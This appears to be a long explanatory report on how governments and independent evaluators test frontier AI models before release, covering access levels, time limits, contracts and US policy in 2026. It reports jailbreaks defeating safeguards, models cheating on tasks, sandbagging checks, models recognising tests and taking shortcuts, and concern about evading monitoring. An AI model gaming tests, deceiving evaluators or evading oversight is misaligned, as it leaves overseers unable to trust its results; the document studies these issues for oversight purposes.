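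The biology results depended partly on whether the model could use software tools. US AISI used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research tasks that PhD-level biologists had also taken. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below the biologists in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing the model alone would have underestimated what a user could do with it and ordinary laboratory software. o1 performed about as well as the comparison models and also improved with tools. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

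US AISI got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI, which also used private ones, reported that it could do so routinely. NIST added that other companies' models had the same weakness and that refusals are not a developer's only protection against misuse. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model. NIST's summary mentions no changes the company made in response.

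In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. They had tested a few subject areas for a limited period, and users would have much longer to discover better techniques. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so someone with a larger budget might have got better performance from the model.

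The institutes gave the same warning about o1. The version they received also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. Staff adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but they thought a version better adapted to tools might score higher. Its difficulty with tools may explain why o1 did so much worse than an older model at software engineering.

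The public learned the results four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. The two companies and the two governments could use the tests to prepare, but customers deciding whether to use a model on its first day did not have the results.

### What a government can add

A private evaluator could have run many of these tests, since US AISI relied heavily on public collections of questions and challenges. In the o1 exercise, however, US AISI also drew on specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were and how far the model's skills would carry over to real attacks. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

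*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote about a year after its founding, explains why a state's secret knowledge is useful in testing. Testers can infer little about danger from a score until they work out how the skill could lead to harm, who would use it and what else that person would need. Working this out in detail often requires very sensitive information about particular weapons and groups. UK AISI wanted to base its tests on these paths to harm and decide in advance which scores would cross a threshold. It was still developing the thresholds, and it considered the science too immature for any outside tester to certify a model as safe.

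UK AISI wanted access to both the planned release version and a helpful-only version of the model, with permission to fine-tune the model and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. It also wanted to talk to the company's own testers and see their results. It wanted a guarantee that the company would not log its tests, because a company that had the test questions could, deliberately or not, train its next model to answer them.

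UK AISI planned three levels of testing and would move to the next only if it found something worrying or surprising:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They cover many subjects but are the least accurate.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff tailor their methods to the model, invent new attacks and bring in some experts.
- The most thorough tests take several weeks. They include full expert red teaming and sometimes studies of how well people do a task with and without the model.

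The institute called this an ideal it had not yet reached. To save time, it designed its experiments and drafted its reports before it received a model. It was also considering doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. In 2025 it had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would hardly have been enough for the first level, let alone for following up a surprising result.

Government testers' access to models without safeguards has improved more than the time they have for testing. CAISI reported in 2026 that developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let UK AISI test it with the cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, turned off, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

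The two institutes tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and searched whole products for security flaws, under agreements that OpenAI has described as voluntary. OpenAI has credited the institutes with improving security. Its account is among the better evidence that government testing changes products, though the company has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works.

Secrecy lets a government use classified knowledge in testing, but it also limits what anyone else can learn. Only UK AISI, the UK government and those the institute chose to tell would know whether its biology results for Sonnet and o1 were reassuring or alarming.

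### Three more companies sign in May 2026

For about its first year, the Trump administration put rapid innovation ahead of safety rules. This changed in spring 2026, partly because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that the company gave only to selected partners. In early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and in effect blacklisted it.

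On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

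By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the models or publish the results with the announcement, and the total seems to include tests done after release, so it is hard to tell how many companies received findings in time to act on them.

The government had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI now had agreements with five of the largest American developers. NIST still described any resulting product improvements as voluntary. It also gave the agreements a purpose beyond safety, which was to help the government understand where the country stood in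 international AI competition.

### The order, the export controls and GPT-5.6

The administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models "up to 30 days" before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the order's assurance that the framework was not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

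Thirty days would be long enough for UK AISI's standard tests and perhaps for its most thorough ones. But "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that handed over a model three days before release would apparently comply.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive American technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The date comes from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Bloomberg later reported that the government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, probably under the same directive. A company would find it very hard to obey such a rule while offering a model to the public.

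Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that officials in Washington and people on Wall Street feared what the models could do in a cyberattack. The government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security, and the models returned on 1 July.

In late June the White House next asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners. Gold's source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the limited release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that "this is not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

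Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, which suggests that what happened to Anthropic was not OpenAI's only reason for agreeing. But OpenAI's executives told reporters that the voluntary framework, which would have given the company an agreed procedure, did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July, about two weeks after the request.

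### A framework the public cannot read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, and that only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules.

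The review would cover only closed models, whose developers keep control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This leaves out open models, which anyone can download and no government can recall after release. To catch dangerous abilities before they spread, early testing is arguably more important for open models than for closed ones. But the most capable models in 2026 were closed, so the government would still review the most likely sources of new dangers.

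On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for security reasons, but wanted the government to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the process.

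The signers argued that without these details nobody could hold the government to account for its power to deny or restrict public access to a model. They also worried that if only the largest companies knew the rules, those companies could shape them to their own advantage, while smaller or open-source developers would have to guess what the government expected. Meanwhile, Congress was considering its own rules without having seen the administration's. The letter did not change the policy, and in November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was still withholding the details.

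### Whether this amounts to licensing

The executive order created no licence requirement, and a developer can legally ignore the framework. Lawfare nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice.

The case for this view is that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and, two weeks later, asked a competitor to limit a third. Any company receiving such a request would have to consider whether it might also get an export-control directive if it refused. *OpenAI Has New AI Models* similarly describes a strange interim period in which working with the government on a launch did not seem very voluntary.

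Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a programme, Glasswing and Daybreak respectively, that gave selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking skills. By August the government had also begun to decide who could take part, according to CNBC's sources, whose account The Next Web summarises in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The companies had previously chosen the participants themselves.

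The administration rejected this description. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quoted an official who said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" and pointed to the executive order. The White House also called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. The official and the sources were all anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily tell who was right about the early-access programmes.

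The official's statement is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. Anthropic did not choose the timing of its withdrawal, and OpenAI said openly that it would have preferred a different kind of release. The administration is right that it has not legally required testing before release. But the government has shown that it can keep a model off the market, and it has asked to approve the first users of another. For the few models that worry officials most, this has much the same effect as requiring a licence.

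The arrangement, which the administration calls voluntary, also lacks some of the protections that licensing normally gives a company. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. A developer outside the August meeting could not read the framework. In that respect, a formal licence might be easier for developers to deal with.

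### Britain loses its early access and regains it

American control over releases also affected the British testers. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

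Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, announcing that only certain American organisations could use it. It said it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also applied to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. UK AISI could presumably use those three models as any customer could, but customers do not get a version with the safeguards removed.

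A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) connected the request to wider concern in the White House about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models. This is a sensible reason for the United States to test first, because a model that finds new software flaws could help anyone who obtains it attack American networks.

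It is a weaker reason for making an ally wait. UK AISI had handled unreleased models for more than two years, and in 2024 the two institutes had tested at the same time. If the British can start only after the Americans finish, they may get only the last few days before release, or have to wait until after the release.

The official also said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to check. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, but the Americans may have reviewed it first.

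The restriction lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access (as cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had privately lobbied for it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

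Britain therefore regained its access through diplomacy, and the same administration or a later one could take it away again. UK AISI depends on companies that are free to refuse it access, and a foreign government can ask them to refuse. On 1 December, the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports results for OpenAI's newest model, tested with its cyber safeguards disabled.

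## GPT-5: how a private evaluator tests an unreleased model

A private evaluator has even less power over a developer than a government institute does. It lacks state backing and classified knowledge, and a company can stop inviting it at any time. Still, METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, has examined several of OpenAI's models before release. Its evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 shows how such a test works and how much it depends on the developer's cooperation.

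### Four weeks before release

METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had 17 working days before it reported to OpenAI and 20 before the public could use the model.

This was a long testing window for the time. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 working days, and they found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Some testers of later models had much less time. But if METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had only six days to act on the preliminary results before its launch date. That is enough time to postpone a release, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

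METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, confirmed this when readers asked. The public record is less clear about which build of that version METR tested. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on how developers document changes to their models, points out that "gpt-5-thinking" is the name of a family. OpenAI sells access to dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but its GPT-5 system card does not give the date of the version that produced the safety results. An outsider who wanted to repeat a test could not be sure of using the same model.

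OpenAI let METR read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions from METR and confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results.

The checklist covered facts about the model's training that only OpenAI knew and that outside testing could not establish. A model's written reasoning is good evidence about its intentions only if the developer has not, deliberately or by accident, trained it to leave out suspicious thoughts. A score on a set of tasks is also hard to interpret if the model saw those tasks in training. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

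METR could not check most of OpenAI's answers to its questions, so it still had to trust the company, but on specific points of fact rather than on a general claim that the model was safe. This is an improvement, because a company that gives a false answer to a precise question can't later say it was misunderstood.

Sato explained that the public version of METR's report leaves out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He added that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

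### What METR asked and what it concluded

METR assessed whether GPT-5, or a slightly improved version that OpenAI might soon make, could cause a catastrophic loss of human control. A model might do this by automating AI research, so that development moved too fast for people to supervise. It might also replicate itself, which the ARC team had looked for in GPT-4. METR concluded that GPT-5 and modest improvements on it were unlikely to pose either risk.

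METR's assessment of GPT-5 also covered near-future models, which made it more useful because a finding about GPT-5 alone would soon have been out of date. When METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November, it could start from the GPT-5 finding and check whether anything important had changed. It judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement.

In its report on that successor, METR described its reasoning in three steps. It checks whether the model's abilities fit the trend of earlier models, extends the trend into the near future, and compares the predicted abilities with those each kind of catastrophe would require. This argument works only while models are well short of the required abilities. It also assumes that the trend will continue, so METR asks the developer about changes in a model's design or training that could cause a sudden jump in ability.

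A model could also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and concluded that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating, in which a model tries to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Without its additional access to the reasoning, METR would have seen only the final output and might have counted some of these attempts as successes.

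METR called the evaluation a big step forward but warned that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work. The following summer, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that developers must ensure that models are not simply learning to evade monitoring, and that an ordinary test before release cannot establish this. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning had the same limitation, though it mattered less because GPT-5 was less capable.

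### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement of GPT-5 is its time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores reveal little about what a model can do in practice. If a model scores 70% on one set of questions and 40% on another, an employer or government cannot tell from those scores what work it could take over.

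The researchers start by timing people with relevant skills on tasks, mostly in software, that take anywhere from seconds to hours. The model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers record whether it succeeds. They plot its success rate against the logarithm of the time people needed. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two, so the short tasks don't bunch together at one end. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

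Suppose an imaginary model attempts nine tasks at each of four lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | Tasks the model solves | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 of 9 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 6 of 9 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 3 of 9 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 256 minutes | 1 of 9 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Each time the tasks become four times as long, the odds of success fall to a quarter of what they were. The odds reach 1 to 1 somewhere between 16 and 64 minutes. This model's time horizon is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 32 minutes because 32 is twice 16 and 64 is twice 32, rather than the ordinary average of 40.

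The curve gives the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. In the example, *h* is 32 minutes and *k* is 1, so the chance of success on a 16-minute task is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%, as in the table. Real results don't follow the curve exactly, so researchers use a computer to find the values of *h* and *k* that fit them best.

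The same curve gives horizons for other levels of reliability. The imaginary model succeeds 80% of the time on 8-minute tasks, a quarter of its 50% horizon. People who want to rely on a model without checking its work may care more about the 80% figure, or a much stricter one.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. The two GPT-5 figures imply a *k* of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on roughly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

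The 2 hours 17 minutes is how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish it much faster or slower. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to tell success from failure. Much office work has neither, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do half of everything people do in two hours.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's score of 137 minutes is well within that range, so the difference between the two models could be partly chance. According to a LessWrong comment on tdko's page, GPT-5 would have scored 161 minutes, almost the same as its successor, if not for spurious failures, which do not reflect what the model can do.

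Such errors matter when ranking two similar models, but they matter less to METR's safety conclusion, which would have held unless the true figure were many times higher. METR could also compare the result with the trend found by Kwa and colleagues, in which the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 did not depart sharply from that trend.

GPT-5's score is now history. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed it within four months, and the best models of 2026 are far ahead of both.

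### The other outside tests of GPT-5

METR studied only some of the risks, and OpenAI relied on the other outside evaluations and the panel of biology specialists for the rest. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measured the model's practical knowledge of virology. Irregular tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks and later published its assessment. Other evaluations tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

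OpenAI gave testers different access depending on what they were testing. Biology and cybersecurity testers could use the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could read its chain of thought, which matters most in tests for scheming. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to retain testers' data, a guarantee similar to the one UK AISI wanted for its own tests.

The range of these tests is one of the exercise's strengths. METR's reassuring result provides almost no evidence about biological risk, because a model can be poor at long independent projects and still give excellent advice to someone who wants to grow a virus.

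### Three levels of access

"Outside testing" could describe any of these arrangements. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to make comparisons easier. Each level includes everything in the level below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters that testers can switch off | Outline of training data, standing instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
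| AL2 | Fine-tuning, probabilities of possible next words, responses from the filters | Settings and tool configurations, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 working days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | The model's internals, custom training methods, full access to the filters | Contents of training data, full internal reports and test records | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

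The GPT-5 evaluation was closest to AL1. METR could see the model's answers and reasoning, and OpenAI told METR that its internal results agreed with METR's. Charnock and colleagues treat such a yes-or-no confirmation as the lowest level of information about a company's own tests. METR's testing window met the AL1 minimum only if it is counted up to the release rather than the preliminary results. OpenAI has not published everything it told METR, so METR may have had more information than AL1 requires on some points and less on others.

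Under this scheme, a major release such as GPT-5 arguably called for AL2, with at least the ability to fine-tune the model. The ARC team had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4 either.

A 2026 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, borrows the three levels but puts raw chain of thought in AL2, so METR's access to GPT-5 would count as partly grey-box. A developer that wants people to understand what it gave testers should list the specific forms of access, because "AL1" or "grey-box" can mean different things to different readers.

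### What deeper access would add

Each additional form of access addresses a particular weakness in black-box testing.

Testers who can see only a model's outputs must run it many times to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, a tester who makes a thousand runs still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. Testers who can also see the probability of each possible next word can find that a dangerous answer is possible even when the model doesn't give it. This makes estimates more precise for the same number of runs, which could partly compensate for a short testing window. It helps less with a long project, in which the danger may come from hundreds of small decisions.

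Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most a model could do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because nobody has found the right way to bring it out. If the model still fails after extra training on similar tasks, it is more likely that it lacks the ability.

With white-box access, testers can look for signs of behaviour that don't appear in a model's answers. They might train a probe, a small program that reads the activity inside the network, to detect when the model is holding back, or sandbagging. METR had to rely on what GPT-5 wrote to judge whether it was sandbagging, so a probe would have provided a second, more independent source of evidence.

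The evidence for white-box methods comes mostly from open models. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried these methods on a closed model, so it is unclear how much the methods would have added in 20 working days. More access also takes more time to use, and a tester with a week and a thousand pages of internal documents will probably not read most of them.

### The security risks

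Developers have security reasons for holding back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the RUSI report, drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the security industry to list seven risks:

- Model theft: an attacker copies the model's weights, or uses large numbers of its answers to train an imitation.
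- Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the company's training methods to build something similar.
- Model manipulation: an attacker changes the model itself, for example by inserting a hidden behaviour or removing its safeguards.
- Safety bypass: an attacker gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
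- Credential compromise: an attacker steals a tester's login details.
- Access persistence: a tester's access stays open after the work has ended, and an attacker uses it.

Deeper access makes the worst outcomes easier. If testers can read a model's weights (white-box access), a thief could steal the weights from them, which can't happen if they can only send the model questions (black-box access). But Hurel and colleagues argue against treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous. Questions and answers alone can be enough to train an imitation of the model, and a stolen password or forgotten account is a threat at any level of access.

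The likelihood of these harms is harder to estimate. The nearest example in the report is Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave approved researchers access to the model in February 2023. But Meta had distributed the weights, which a test like METR's does not require. The other examples include a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, flaws in commercial software and criminals misusing chatbots. None involves an evaluator leaking a closed model that it was testing before release. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

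Google funded the RUSI project and, as a developer, has an interest in how strictly the industry controls access. Even so, the report favours more outside testing with proportionate security rather than blanket restrictions.

Developers can reduce many of these risks without giving testers less to work with. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let testers run approved operations remotely, including some that examine the model's internals. They can also set accounts to expire automatically, limit each tester to the material the test requires, and record what everyone does. Where this isn't enough, testers can work on the company's premises.

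These measures require skilled staff, and some risks would remain. For example, an evaluator that works with several developers might unintentionally pass useful knowledge from one to another.

On balance, the security argument against handing over weights or leaving access open is strong, but the argument against AL2 is much weaker, because companies have already offered fine-tuning and word probabilities to some ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. The case for AL3 depends more on the model. A review like METR's may be enough if the model's written reasoning is still a reliable guide, but testers who have reason to doubt that reasoning need some way to examine the model without relying on it.

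### What evaluators agree to

An evaluator that receives confidential information also accepts limits on what it can publish. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside assessors, which show these limits in unusual detail.

Under one of the extracts, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. Each snapshot of a model counts as unreleased until the public can use it.

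That last definition matters because outsiders often test a snapshot that differs from the final product. If an evaluator found a serious problem in a July snapshot and OpenAI released a different version in August, the finding would apparently remain confidential unless OpenAI agreed to its publication. If OpenAI cancelled the release because of the problem, the public might not learn why.

Another, less restrictive extract ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on a generally available version of the model. An evaluator could therefore repeat its test on the public model and report the result, but it might not be able to reproduce a finding that depended on raw reasoning or on a version without safeguards.

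OpenAI describes the extracts as illustrative, so METR's contract may have differed. OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before publication. METR disclosed that it worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of its report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for these terms, and both are reasonable. Non-disclosure agreements allow it to share information it would otherwise withhold, and reviewing reports lets it protect secrets and correct factual errors. METR also thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence. Without some promise of confidentiality, there would probably have been no assurance checklist for GPT-5.

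The objection to requiring a company's approval is that the company could delay or block a conclusion it dislikes. It can protect its secrets by removing them from the report and correct errors by commenting on a draft, without having to approve the report. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed or blocked any conclusion about GPT-5, and METR published that the model had cheated. But METR's main conclusion was favourable, so the case can't show what OpenAI would have done with an alarming one.

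### Money and goodwill

OpenAI offers to compensate assessors with money or free use of its models, whatever their results. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments, accepts nothing for others, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applies.

These rules prevent a company from openly buying a good result, but an evaluator may still want the company to invite it back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this incentive with that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to a competitor if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

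The comparison is useful but not exact. Banks needed good ratings to sell their securities, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model without any evaluator's approval, so it has less reason to shop around for a lenient one. The greater danger is probably the dependence on access that Lawrence Chan described, which could also lead evaluators to phrase their criticism gently.

Most of METR's published evaluations depended on cooperation from developers. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven reports from September 2024 to November 2025. Eight were partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR produced the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. Once a model is public, an evaluator can test it and publish the results without anyone's approval. But an evaluator that waits until then cannot warn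 anyone before release, and the developer has no obligation to answer its questions.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry about influences less obvious than money or access. Evaluators and company staff often know each other and share ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator with no financial interest in a company may still overlook the same problems as the people who work there.

### The AEF-1 standard

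Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published its AEF-1 standard in 2025. Beth Barnes of METR and researchers from several other organisations helped write it. SecureBio, which also helped develop the standard, has described how it applies the main conditions:

- Access: testers should get a version as close as possible to the planned product, and SecureBio also asks for one without safeguards. If its access was not good enough to judge a risk, it says so in its public report.
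- Conflicts of interest: SecureBio discloses its funding, refuses payment that depends on results, and gives no developer control over its work.
- Autonomy: evaluators choose their methods and control the analysis and wording of their own reports.
- Transparency: reports describe the tests, tools, model versions and time available.
- Sensitive information: developers see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results to hide poor performance. SecureBio also withholds details that would help someone cause harm, and states whether any cuts affect its conclusions.

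Under the standard, people also should not take part in evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member own shares in it. Kalkar and colleagues note this rule approvingly.

SecureBio has also added protections in case a developer trains its model on the tests. It keeps some tasks to itself and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A large gap would suggest the other tasks had leaked. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests so it can search for copies. It gives companies overall scores instead of results for each task.

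OpenAI has accepted much of the case for transparency. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. According to its summary in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose the system they tested, the tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, the resources they had, and how they checked the results. An evaluator following AEF-1 would report most of this anyway.

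SecureBio and OpenAI differ more over publication. AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, gives a developer no say over the findings, whereas OpenAI's published contract terms require OpenAI to approve publication. In practice, both sets of terms may often lead to the same report, and SecureBio has published independent reports on OpenAI models. The results would differ if a company regarded an embarrassing finding as confidential.

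AEF-1 also can't make a company cooperate. It requires "sufficient" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify which kinds of access each test needs. An evaluator that considers its access insufficient can say so publicly or refuse the work. Refusing may protect its reputation, but the model then goes untested or is tested by a less demanding evaluator.

### Proposals to separate testers from developers

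More ambitious proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but the Forum represents the developers, so the industry as a whole could still influence who received the money.

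Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and evaluators from running the fund. The law would require developers to pay, a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator, and another body would decide which organisations were qualified. If a developer refused to share information, an arbitrator could order it to do so. Evaluators could also conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so companies would not benefit from withholding it. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and work in the field that such a system would expand.

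American drug regulation is partly similar, since companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products but do not choose the reviewer. This arrangement would be harder to copy in AI because there are few qualified evaluators, their methods are still changing, and developers have good reason to ask whether an evaluator they did not choose can keep a powerful model secure. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and designed for the particular purpose, which leaves the decision with the developer. To address the security concern, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check evaluators before approving them.

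Such a system would need new laws and institutions, but OpenAI and METR could make a smaller reform by changing their contracts. OpenAI could keep its right to remove trade secrets and dangerous details while giving up its right to approve the rest of the report. It would keep most of the protection it cites as its reason for the review, and METR's next favourable conclusion would be more convincing because readers would know that METR could have published an unfavourable one.

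## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6: tests without a clear verdict

METR reached a conclusion about GPT-5 from its own tests, but in 2026 outside testers examined two newer models before release and could not answer their main question about either. Apollo looked for signs of deception in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and decided it had learned too little to offer an assessment. METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's shortcuts.

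Testers reached no clear verdict partly because they were short of time. The models had also become harder to test, because they often recognised that they were being tested or found a way to score well without doing the work.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most 12 days.

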